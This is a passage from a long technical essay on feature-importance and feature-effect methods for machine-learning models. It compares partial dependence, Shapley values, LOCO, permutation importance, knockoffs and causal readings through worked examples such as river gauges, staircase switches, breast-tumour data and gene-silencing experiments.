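Apley concludes that conditional curves are of little use for showing the effect of a single feature, because they mix in the effects of the others. Even when this mixing makes a curve badly biased for that purpose, the curve can be exactly right for Laura's question. If she knows only a student's Portuguese grade, she should expect a higher maths grade from a student who is good at Portuguese, partly because such students tend to study more.

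Accumulated local effects need more data, because each interval must contain enough examples. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, using simulations with known true curves. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the model was a well-tuned set of boosted trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With 1,250 examples, the squared error of the accumulated curve for one of these features was 0.016 when they used every example both to train the model and to draw the curve. It was 0.047 when they trained on 80% of the examples and drew the curve from the rest. In these simulations, having fewer examples did more harm than reusing the training data, which analysts sometimes avoid for fear of biasing the curve.

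### Inputs that never occur

Ordinary partial dependence requires predictions for every kind of student with, for example, an 18 in Portuguese, including students who missed half the year. If no such student exists, these predictions don't affect the expected loss. Two networks could then both be ideal predictors and agree about every real student, but differ by ten points on the imaginary ones. Their ordinary partial dependence curves would differ even though the networks contain the same information about the phenomenon. When features depend on each other this strongly, ordinary partial dependence fails the continuity condition, so it is not a property descriptor.

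An auditor may want those predictions anyway, as a bank does if applicants can type anything into its online form. Chen and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic probing in two experiments, one for each purpose, using two versions of Shapley values. Both versions draw values for the features treated as unknown, but one ignores the known features and can produce impossible combinations, while the other draws values that fit the known features.

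For the audit, they trained a model on records from a lending site to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then set the features to their average values one at a time, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the unrealistic version of the Shapley values. The realistic version gives credit to features that are merely correlated with those the model uses, and changing such features doesn't affect the model's output.

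The scientific case combined real measurements of gene activity in patients with leukaemia with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was linear and trained to use as few genes as possible. When several genes are active together, such a model may use one almost arbitrarily and leave out the rest. The version of the explanation with realistic probing shared the credit among them, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Part of the problem lay in the model, though. With a variant that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the explanation shared the credit even without realistic probing.

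Researchers disagree about which version is better in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the unrealistic version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues reject it for risk management because it can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that shuffle features without restriction are flawed, and propose replacements that reduce or remove the need for predictions far from the data. Their advice follows from the argument about imaginary students when the goal is scientific inference, but it is too strong as a rule for audits, since the bank has a good reason to test strange applications. An auditor who wants to know how much the model relies on income among the bank's actual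 customers should still avoid impossible customers.

Realistic inputs are hard to produce because the analyst has to model how all the other features vary with the chosen one. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this can be harder than the original prediction problem, and that current software often offers only the versions that use unrealistic inputs.

### Eight questions and their methods

Freiesleben and colleagues match eight kinds of question to existing methods. Four are about students in general and four about a particular student.

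| About | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All students | What is the best estimate of the maths grade from this feature alone? | Conditional partial dependence |
| All students | How much worse would predictions be without this feature, if we still had the others? | Conditional feature importance |
| All students | What is this feature's average share in predictive accuracy, across all combinations of the others? | SAGE, a method based on Shapley values |
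| All students | Under which realistic conditions does a chosen grade occur? | None in 2022; patient rule induction in the published version |
| One student | How does the best estimate change with this feature if the others stay at this student's values? | Individual conditional expectation curve |
| One student | How much worse would the prediction for this student be without this feature? | None in 2022; individual conditional importance in the published version |
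| One student | What is this feature's average share in this student's prediction? | Conditional Shapley values |
| One student | Which realistic conditions, similar to this student's, go with a chosen grade? | Plausible counterfactuals |

The two questions that had no method in the preprint now each have one. Both methods already existed but were missing from the preprint's list. The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published patient rule induction in 1999. It trims thin slices off the data until it reaches a region where the outcome is unusually high. Its answers are less stable than a single number or curve because it has to describe many features at once. Individual conditional importance dates from 2019 at the latest.

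Laura can use the same network for several of these questions. The 90% interval for the conditional importance of the Portuguese grade excludes zero, which is evidence that the grade carries information about maths that the other features lack. For one student with a poor maths grade, a mediocre Portuguese grade and 6 absences, a plausible counterfactual was a similar student with 3 absences and a better expected grade. This gives a teacher a reason to study attendance, but it isn't evidence that better attendance would have helped.

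Freiesleben and colleagues use the table to explain why interpretability methods so often disagree. Two descriptors of the same quantity must converge as the data grow, so if they keep disagreeing, they describe different quantities. This argument is convincing for methods with a stated target. But many heatmaps have no stated target, and when they disagree, we can't use the argument to determine whether they describe different quantities or at least one is wrong.

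Many of the methods in the table also lack an established way to calculate the uncertainty of their results. In a summary of their guide to feature importance, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) still describe full statistical inference from black-box models as a goal for future research.

### Where the framework stops

Laura could have answered her question without a network by averaging the actual maths grades of the students at each Portuguese grade. In slides for a 2024 talk, Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that estimating directly from the data is often better. They mention targeted learning, which estimates the quantity from the data and corrects for bias. Early comparisons suggest it may be the better choice for standard tasks such as measuring feature importance. Using a model makes more sense when scientists have access to the model but not the data behind it, or have already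 built it to make predictions. It can also help when features are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to measure or haven't happened yet, because the model can predict the missing outcomes. If a readable model predicts equally well, Freiesleben and colleagues would use that instead, but they think such models are often hard to find.

The theory assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging population. Laura's data come from two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006, and her confidence bands don't account for possible differences between those students and students elsewhere or today. Students who share a teacher are also not fully independent, which probably makes the bands too narrow.

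All eight answers describe associations. Laura can't use them to determine whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades unless she adds causal assumptions that the network cannot supply.

Images, sound and video raise another problem, because their features are pixels or sound frequencies rather than the concepts researchers care about. The expected diagnosis given that one pixel is dark is well defined, but it is not something doctors need to know. In the pancreas study, the researchers were interested in the distance between fat cells and islets, but it was not an input to their networks, so they had to measure it separately. Freiesleben and colleagues consider translating between such concepts and low-level features one of the most pressing problems in interpretability research.

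Finally, the confidence bands rely on the errors averaging out. In the preprint, Freiesleben and colleagues required the learning algorithm to be unbiased, meaning that the average of many networks, each trained on a fresh sample, would be the ideal predictor. They called this assumption strong and untestable. The published version requires the resulting curve to be unbiased and points to statistical corrections that can help.

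In Heiß and colleagues' simulation with 1,250 examples, ordinary partial dependence curves for the boosted trees, drawn from held-back data, had a typical bias of 0.54, while the standard deviation between repetitions was only about 0.11. A band of two standard deviations either side would have missed the true curve over much of its range. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation fell to about 0.06 but the bias only to 0.42, so the band would have been narrower and missed the true curve more often. Much of this bias probably came from unrealistic inputs, since accumulated curves for the same kind of model had a bias of only 0.15 with the smaller sample and 0.05 with the larger. Heiß and colleagues could calculate the bias because they had written the true function themselves. Laura has no true function to compare with, and retraining her network would not reveal an error that every version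 of it shares.

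## Different meanings of an important feature

Laura chose a question and then looked for a method to answer it, whereas the bicycle analyst started with two methods, permutation importance and leaving one covariate out (LOCO), and now has to work out which questions her rankings answer. The analyst's approach is probably more common. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which people from industry and science chose between interpretability methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as how recent a method was or whether its output matched their intuition.

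### Five ways to be irrelevant

Before testing a drug, a statistician states exactly what it would mean for the drug to have no effect. Raskutti and colleagues do the same for features. They define five main kinds of "null importance", their term for a precise statement of what makes a feature irrelevant.

| Notion | Feature $j$ is irrelevant if | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x)$ never changes when only $x_j$ changes | Does this model use the feature? |
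| Marginal | $I(X_j; Y) = 0$ | Does the feature tell us anything on its own? |
| Conditional | $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$ | Does it tell us anything the other features don't? |
| Risk-based | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | Can we predict as well without it? |
| Causal | $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = b))$ for all $a$, $b$ | Would setting it to another value change the outcome? |

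Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two quantities are statistically independent. $R^*$ is the smallest expected loss that any model of a chosen type can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the smallest it can reach without feature $j$. The expression $\mathrm{do}(X_j = a)$ means that someone sets the feature to $a$, as the experimenter set the barometer's needle by hand. Functional irrelevance also has local versions, which require only that the prediction stays the same near one input.

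Conditional and risk-based irrelevance coincide if the loss is lowest when a model predicts the whole distribution of the outcome correctly, and the models are flexible enough to do so. With less flexible models, the two can differ. Suppose $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_2 = X_1^2$. Then $X_2$ is conditionally irrelevant, because it adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. But it is relevant under the risk-based definition if the models are linear, because a linear function of $X_1$ alone cannot fit $X_1^2$.

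### One river, four rankings

The answers can differ even when every relationship is a straight line and every model is ideal. Raskutti and colleagues mention a chain of three features that leads to an outcome, and Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, work out part of it. To make it concrete, suppose a river has three gauges above a town. $X_1$ is the water level at the highest gauge, $X_2$ at the middle one and $X_3$ at the lowest, and $Y$ is the level in the town, all measured from their averages:

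$$X_2 = X_1 + \gamma, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + \delta, \qquad Y = X_3 + \varepsilon.$$

$X_1$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The noises $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, which might come from side streams, are independent and also have variance 1. The four levels therefore have variances 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Highest gauge, $X_1$ | Middle gauge, $X_2$ | Lowest gauge, $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
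| Variance of $Y$ explained alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rise in squared error when left out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Effect on $Y$ of raising the level by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Explained alone.** If only $X_1$ is known, the best prediction of $Y$ is $X_1$, because the later noises average zero. That prediction has variance 1, so it explains 1 of the 4 units of variance in $Y$. Likewise, $X_2$ explains 2 and $X_3$ explains 3. A town that can afford only one gauge would want these numbers. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) recommends this kind of importance for judging what a cheap measurement can predict by itself.

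**Left out.** With all three gauges, the best prediction is $X_3$, and its squared error is 1, the variance of $\varepsilon$. Leaving out $X_1$ or $X_2$ doesn't change the error, but leaving out $X_3$ raises it to 2, because the best prediction is then $X_2$. These increases of 0, 0 and 1 are the LOCO scores, which suit a town that has three gauges and must close one. The zeros depend on the lowest gauge, $X_3$, working. If it broke, also losing the middle gauge, $X_2$, would raise the error by another 1.

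**Shapley shares.** Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide the earnings of a team among its players. For feature $j$ out of $p$ features, it is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other features and $v(S)$ is the value of knowing the features in $S$. The weights amount to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives. If $v$ is the variance explained, the six orders give:

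| Order of arrival | Highest gauge adds | Middle gauge adds | Lowest gauge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, middle, lowest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest, lowest, middle | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle, highest, lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle, lowest, highest | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest, highest, middle | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lowest, middle, highest | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

The shares add up to 3, the variance that the gauges explain together. If three agencies each ran one gauge and sold a joint forecast, they could use the shares to split the payment. The town should not use the shares to decide which gauge to close, because the highest gauge has a positive share even though the forecast is just as good without it.

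**Raising the level.** Releasing enough water to raise the river by 1 at any of the three gauges also raises every level downstream by 1. An engineer choosing where to hold water back before a flood would want these numbers, and by this measure all three places are equally good.

Only the effects of raising the level depend on the direction of causation, and the data cannot reveal that direction here, just as in the barometer example. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) makes this point about a chain $X \to Z \to Y$ and a fork $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$. In the river example, a fork in which $X_3$ influences both $Y$ and $X_2$, and $X_2$ influences $X_1$, would produce exactly the same data if the influences had suitable strengths. The other rows of the table would not change, but the effects would become 0, 0 and 1. People reject the fork because they know that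 water flows downhill.

Janssen and colleagues conclude that a score meant to explain data should be positive for every feature that causes the outcome, is caused by it, or shares a cause with it. This rule is sensible for mapping associations, but it would count a barometer reading as important for storms even though the reading doesn't cause them.

### What a Shapley value divides

Shapley's formula works with any $v$, and different choices of $v$ can divide the same prediction differently. Suppose all three gauges read 2. The ideal predictor, $f(x) = x_3$, then predicts 2 for the town, which is 2 above the average prediction.

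| Value of knowing the features in $S$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction with all other features at a baseline of 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The expected prediction, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The expected prediction if someone sets those levels, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)]$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With the baseline, only $X_3$ gets credit, because it is the only input in the formula. With expected predictions, a reading of 2 at any gauge is enough to expect a 2 at the lowest gauge, so the first gauge added gets all the credit. Each gauge is first in a third of the orders, so the three share the credit equally. Setting the levels gives the same result as long as water flows downhill. In the fork, setting the levels would give 0, 0 and 2, even though the data and the model are the same.

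To find which features carry information in the data as they naturally occur, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends the version with expected predictions. It reports finding no earlier method with valid confidence intervals for this kind of importance score.

Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, also starts from a baseline, $b$. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the average gradient on the way by the distance that feature $j$ has moved. If $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the score is

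$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right|_{z(t)} dt, \qquad z(t) = (1 - t)\,b + t\,x.$$

For the river it also gives 0, 0 and 2.

Some statisticians doubt that Shapley values are worth using. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that for squared error, a Shapley value is a weighted average of a feature's LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) scores over all the smaller models. They question whether a feature's contribution to these models matters, since most of them predict badly. They also say that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning, whereas a LOCO score is the rise in error when the feature is left out.

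Verdinelli and Wasserman also show that Shapley values can assign importance to a feature that plays no part in the outcome. Suppose ten features, each with variance 1, always equal one another, and the outcome is the sum of the first nine. The outcome's variance is 81, and the Shapley values divide it equally, giving 8.1 to every feature, including the tenth. LOCO gives all ten a zero, which could wrongly suggest that none of them matters. Verdinelli and Wasserman find no perfect measure but recommend a slightly modified LOCO as the simplest and most reliable.

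Yasenov and Adams-Cohen disagree that it is a mistake to credit a feature that only stands in for another. In one of their examples, the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, and a third feature $Q$ correlates with $Z$ but does not affect the outcome. If the correlation is 0.9, $Q$ gets about 13.5% of the explained variance, because it helps predict the outcome when $W$ is known but $Z$ is not.

In Wasserman's later work, the choice also depends on the purpose. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) recommends LOCO for deciding which features to keep or acquire, and proposes a different measure for describing how a shared signal is spread over correlated measurements, such as genes that are active together. It also proves that conditional permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with one that fits the other features, has the same target as LOCO. In the river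 example, replacing $X_3$ this way raises the squared error by 2, twice its LOCO score. Shuffling $X_3$ freely among the days raises the error by 6.

### What a zero score establishes

Raskutti and colleagues separate the notion of irrelevance that a method targets from what its scores can prove. A method might guarantee that every irrelevant feature scores zero, that every feature scoring zero is irrelevant, or both. Many methods guarantee only one of these, even with unlimited data.

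| Method | Target | Do irrelevant features always score zero? | Does zero prove irrelevance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Marginal | Yes | No |
| Mutual information | Marginal | Yes | Yes |
| LOCO | Risk-based | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley share of explained variance | Risk-based | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Functional, along the path | Yes | No |
| Partial dependence | Functional | Yes | No |

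Correlation fails when $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is symmetric around zero, because the rising and falling halves of the curve cancel. Integrated gradients can fail in the same way. For $f(x) = x(1 - x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, so the attribution is zero.

Partial dependence can also hide an effect because it averages over the other features. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent with mean zero, the curve for $x_1$ is flat, since $x_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$. Yet raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the prediction by 2 when $x_2 = 2$ and lowers it by 2 when $x_2 = -2$. The flat curve correctly shows that the average prediction stays the same as $x_1$ changes.

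Some features matter only together. A staircase lamp often has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up, so $Y = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$. If people leave each switch up or down at random, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whichever position one switch is in, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. Each switch is therefore marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. The variance of $Y$ is 0.25, and a model that leaves out one switch explains none of it. The two LOCO scores therefore add up to twice the total variance, whereas in the river example they added up to only a third of the explained variance. Each switch has a Shapley value of 0.125.

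Under the causal definition, the first switch is causally irrelevant, even though flipping it changes every lamp. If someone set it to "up" in every house, half the lamps would still be on, as before, so the distribution of $Y$ would not change. Raskutti and colleagues nevertheless list features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations, which fits common sense better than it fits their definition.

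Zheng and Raskutti's method, MinShap, scores each feature by the smallest contribution it makes in any order, instead of the average. In the river example, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly marks the two upper gauges as redundant. In the staircase example, it gives both switches 0. The method works only if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti argue that this holds whenever the outcome causes none of the features and no effects cancel by coincidence.

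Their argument does not account for some cases. Suppose the features are a thermometer's reading and its calibration error, and the outcome depends on the true temperature. The calibration error alone does not help predict the outcome, but combined with the reading, it gives the true temperature. MinShap would discard the calibration error even though it is useful.

Knockoffs offer a guarantee about a whole list of selected features instead of a single score. The analyst creates a fake copy of every feature that contains no extra information about the outcome. Swapping a real feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of the features and copies unchanged. She then compares the importance scores of each real feature and its copy. If a feature is conditionally irrelevant, its copy is as likely to score higher as the feature itself, so the number of copies that score clearly higher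 indicates how many real features do so by chance. She can then choose a cut-off that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below, say, 10%. This requires knowing how the features depend on one another well enough to build the copies.

### What a high score establishes

Ewald and colleagues show that a high permutation importance can also be misleading. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be identical, let $Y$ be independent of both, and let all three have variance 1. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, with a squared error of 1. After $X_1$ is shuffled, it no longer matches $X_2$, and the error rises to 3. $X_1$ therefore gets an importance of 2, although it is independent of $Y$.

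Models can learn such terms from data. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two nearly identical features were independent of the outcome, but a linear model learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, and permutation importance marked both features as relevant.

Their guide sorts methods by three questions a doctor might ask about a biomarker. Is it associated with the disease? Is it still associated once all the other biomarkers are known? Is it still associated once some chosen group of them is known? No single score is enough to answer more than one of these questions. A nonzero conditional permutation importance means that the feature is associated with the outcome given all the other features, whatever the model. A nonzero LOCO score means the same if the models with and without the feature are both ideal. A nonzero ordinary permutation importance proves an association only if the feature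 is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome, which is rarely realistic.

So the bicycle analyst does not have to choose between her rankings. Temperature and season have clearly positive LOCO scores, so they probably contain information about rentals that the other features lack. A high permutation score means that her random forest relies on a feature, but that feature may only repeat information in the others or, in the worst case, have nothing to do with rentals. To find out which single measurement predicts rentals best, she should train a model on each feature alone, because neither ranking measures this.

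### Importance to a model, an algorithm or a process

The analyst must also decide which of the three kinds of importance in *xplainfi* to measure, because each takes a different amount of work. To study one fixed model, she only has to test it on unseen data. To study the learning algorithm, she has to retrain it on many samples and see how the scores vary. To study the process that generated the data, she needs something close to the ideal predictor, which usually means trying many kinds of model or combining them.

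The paper's example has four features and an outcome $y = 2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. The feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ is pure noise. The permutation importance of $x_2$ was about 2% of that of $x_1$ in a random forest and less than 0.1% in boosted trees. The forest evidently used $x_2$ as a partial substitute for $x_1$.

In the LOCO test, leaving the pure noise feature $x_4$ out of a random forest increased the error by only 0.004, but the $p$-value was below $10^{-32}$. The forest did predict slightly worse without $x_4$, probably because such forests, by default, consider fewer features at each split when they have fewer to choose from. The result is therefore correct about the algorithm, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_4$ matters in the process that generated the data, and a larger sample would only have made the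 result more significant.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well six learning methods recover a feature's importance in the process that generates the data. They ran 50 simulations of each of 48 settings in which they could calculate the right answers. Two of the methods were tabular foundation models, networks that can make predictions for a new table of data from examples supplied as input, without further training. These two did best at measuring what each feature explains alone. For curved relationships, their typical errors in a feature's relative importance were 0.014 and 0.019, compared with 0.053 to 0.098 for three kinds of boosted trees. Part of the gap may be due to the test's design, because the boosted trees had to reuse tuning choices made for the full set of features.

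LOCO's success depended more on the type of relationship than on which of these five models it used. It picked out about 94% to 99% of the active features for simple relationships, and about 79% to 83% when features mattered only in pairs. With a linear model, it picked out only about 37% of the paired features. A method with the right target can therefore still give a wrong answer if the model has not learned the relationship.

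### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues separated these sources of disagreement in a simulation. They built ten mechanisms with 18 features each, of which six had a designed role and twelve were independent noise. They generated seven datasets of 50, 500 and 5,000 samples for each mechanism. For methods that query a trained model, they mostly supplied the true function instead, so that training errors could not affect the results. Methods that compare models with different features, such as LOCO, still required training those models.

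The methods included the lasso, SAGE and the generalized covariance measure (GCM). The lasso is a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. SAGE computes Shapley values for the reduction in loss. GCM predicts both a feature and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of errors vary together.

| Mechanism | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sum of six features | Every notion of relevance agrees, so this served as a baseline |
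| Sum of squares | Correlation, the lasso and GCM missed the features |
| Products of pairs | Correlation and the lasso missed the features, LOCO and GCM did poorly, and MinShap gave zero to everything |
| Pairs that work like staircase switches | The same failures as for products |
| Features with near-copies that play no part in the outcome | Correlation credited the copies; MinShap gave zero to all six; the lasso and knockoffs did well |
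| Hidden causes behind both features and outcome | No feature affects the outcome, so any credit is wrong as a causal claim |
| Two chains like the river | SAGE and correlation credited the upstream features; MinShap did not |
| Near-identical pairs, both in the formula | LOCO credited hardly any feature; integrated gradients and permutation importance credited both members of each pair |
| Features alongside their noisy squares, with linear models | The lasso credited the squares |
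| Some features affect only the spread of the outcome | These cannot improve a prediction of the mean, so squared error gives them no credit |

Some of these failures disappear if the question changes. SAGE did worst on the chains when judged by conditional relevance, but the upstream features do cause the outcome, so someone looking for places to intervene would want them included. The lasso's result for the squares was also correct if the question was which features help a linear model.

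In other cases, a method failed by its own standard. LOCO should have found the features that act through products of pairs, because predictions get worse without either member. It missed them because the boosted trees had not learned the interactions well enough. MinShap should have credited the features that have near-copies, but their true contributions were small, and taking the smallest of many noisy estimates pushed their scores down to zero. The patterns were much the same with 5,000 samples as with 500, though knockoffs became better at telling the real features from their copies.

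### Ductal and lobular tumours

The same team compared twelve methods on real data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour measurements. They used 461 breast tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. For each tumour they kept 300 measurements: 150 of messenger RNA, 100 of microRNA and 50 of proteins. A random forest of 50 trees scored 0.770 at distinguishing the two types in held-out tumours, measured on the same scale as the score for Goodfire's classifier.

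MinShap again gave every feature a score of zero, so the team left it out and compared the other eleven lists of scores. The main difference, which accounted for 80.1% of the variation, was between methods that spread importance over many features and methods that concentrated it on a few. Correlation, LOCO and the other risk-based methods spread it widely. Raskutti and colleagues suggest that most of the features carry some information about the tumour type.

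Noise could produce the same pattern. Half the features had a correlation of 0.72 or higher with at least one other feature, so leaving one of them out would hardly change the predictions. The LOCO scores came from a test set of about 138 tumours, and the team ignored their signs before comparing the lists. Small random errors in the scores would then look like importance spread over 300 features. The risk-based methods also used boosted trees instead of the random forest, so part of the disagreement may come from the difference between the models.

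A further 13.8% of the variation seemed to separate conditional from functional relevance. Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probabilities changed sharply across its range. Knockoffs, however, gave no evidence that it added information beyond the other features. Conversely, the lasso and knockoffs both ranked one microRNA highly, although its partial dependence curve was nearly flat.

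The protein E-cadherin got modest scores from both groups of methods, although pathologists already use its loss to recognize lobular tumours. E-cadherin holds beta-catenin at the cell membrane, and lobular tumours tend to lose both, which may be why beta-catenin appeared redundant in the knockoffs analysis. A pathologist choosing one more protein to stain for could reasonably skip beta-catenin, while a biologist studying how lobular tumours lose their structure would have good reason to keep it on the list.

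## Questions about causes and biological mechanisms

A biologist who keeps beta-catenin on the list may next want to know what happens to a cell that loses it. She cannot learn this from the rankings, because they all came from tumours that nobody had altered. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges such questions on a ladder. The lowest rung holds questions of association, such as how common lobular tumours are among tumours with little beta-catenin. The next rung holds questions of intervention, such as what would happen if someone removed the protein. The top rung holds counterfactual questions about a case that has already happened, such as whether a particular patient's tumour would have been ductal if it had kept its beta-catenin.

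An answer on one rung, even from a perfect experiment, does not settle the question on the rung above. If a researcher sets the first switch of the staircase lamp at random in many houses, half the lamps are on at either setting. The result would be the same if the first switch were a dummy and the second controlled the lamp alone. But in a house where the lamp is on, flipping the first switch would have turned it off only if the switch was real. The researcher could find out by flipping it again in the same house, but a biologist who sequences the RNA in a cell destroys the cell and cannot test it twice.

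### When an association is also an effect

The ideal predictor for squared error outputs $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, which depends only on how the features and the outcome vary together. Two causal stories that imply the same data, such as the river and the fork, therefore have the same ideal predictor, and more data or a better network won't help tell them apart. Freiesleben and colleagues make this point against Watson, who had interpreted the results of some interpretability methods as causal. Further assumptions can make it possible to distinguish the two stories, and randomization is the simplest.

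Let $Y^{x}$ be the outcome a case would have if someone set its feature $X$ to $x$. The proof that Raskutti and colleagues give needs three conditions:

- $Y^{x}$ is independent of $X$, as when a coin toss decides each case's value (randomization);
- a case whose feature equals $x$ has the outcome $Y^{x}$ (consistency);
- every value of interest occurs in the data (positivity).

Then

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y^{x} \mid X = x) = P(Y^{x}) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x)).$$

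The first equality follows from consistency, the second from randomization, and the last from the definition of "do". A model's average prediction among cases with $X = x$ then estimates the effect of setting $X$ to $x$.

Ordinary partial dependence can still miss a causal effect. Suppose doctors randomize the dose of a drug, the dose fixes the level of a hormone, and only the hormone affects the symptoms. A model given the dose and the hormone level can predict the symptoms perfectly from the hormone level alone. Its partial dependence curve for the dose will then be flat, even though the dose determines the symptoms.

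Without randomization, an analyst can sometimes use other measured features instead. A backdoor path is a chain of causal links between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature, as in reading ← pressure → storm. A set of features $C$ meets the backdoor criterion if none of them is an effect of $X$ and together they block every such path. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) gives the standard derivation:

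$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) &= \sum_c P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), c)\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) \\
&= \sum_c P(Y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) \\
&= \sum_c P(Y \mid x, c)\,P(c).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the cases by $c$. The second holds because every backdoor path is blocked, so cases with the same $c$ have the same outcomes whether someone set $x$ or it arose naturally. The third holds because setting $x$ cannot change $c$.

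Partial dependence computes the same sum. If $C$ consists of all the other features in the model and $f$ is the ideal predictor, then

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x, C)] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, c]\,P(c) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)].$$

The survey *Causality Learning* (2020) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that uses partial dependence curves to look for causal relationships in this way.

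For a storm model that includes both the barometer reading and the air pressure, the curve for the reading is flat at 0.20. The coin-toss experiment would find the same result, but the curve can be calculated without anyone moving the needle. If the needle drove the pressure, the data and the curve would be the same, but the curve would be wrong because pressure would be an effect of the reading. Whether the backdoor criterion holds depends on what causes what, and a model's accuracy is no evidence about that. The calculation also needs enough days with each combination of reading and pressure, and only ten days in the table had falling pressure and a steady reading.

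### Effects on a prediction and effects on the world

A feature's effect on a prediction is easy to measure, because anyone can change a model's input and watch the output. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) distinguishes two such effects. The natural direct effect is the change in the output when one feature changes and the others keep their observed values, and the paper proves that partial dependence plots show this. The total effect is the change in the output when the other features also respond to the first, as worked out with a causal model.

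In the river example, the ideal predictor uses only the lowest gauge, so raising the input for the highest gauge by 1 has no direct effect on the prediction. If the analyst also lets the extra water flow downstream, the lowest gauge and the prediction both rise by 1, which is the total effect. An auditor checking whether a bank's model uses applicants' postcodes needs the direct effect, while someone asking how moving house would change the bank's offer needs the total effect, since rent and income may change too.

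Neither version is by itself an effect on the world, as the network given only the barometer reading shows. The total effect on the river forecast matches what would happen in the town only because the town's level really follows the lowest gauge.

### What a gene-silencing score measures

Biologists can now run randomized experiments on a large scale. In a typical experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to silence a different gene in each of many cells, then count RNA molecules to see how active the other genes are. If the gene silenced in each cell is chosen at random, average differences from untreated cells are effects of the silencing. Several groups train models to predict these effects, but they disagree about how to score the predictions. Raskutti and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is about which question to ask.

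Silencing almost any gene can disturb a cell, so part of the response may be the same whichever gene it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silencing genes A, B and C raises the activity of a stress gene by 4, 5 and 6 units. A model predicts a rise of 5 for every silenced gene and no change for untreated cells. It has learned what the treatments share and nothing about any one gene. In the notation of Raskutti and colleagues, where $A$ records whether a cell was treated at all and $G$ records which gene it lost, $I(A; f(G)) > 0$ but $I(G; f(G) \mid A = 1) = 0$. How good the model looks depends on the baseline:

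| Baseline | Cells in the score | Baseline's squared error | Model's squared error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Treated | 25.7 | 0.67 | 97% |
| Best single number, 3.75 | Treated and untreated, each condition counting equally | 5.19 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Best single number, 5 | Treated | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0% |

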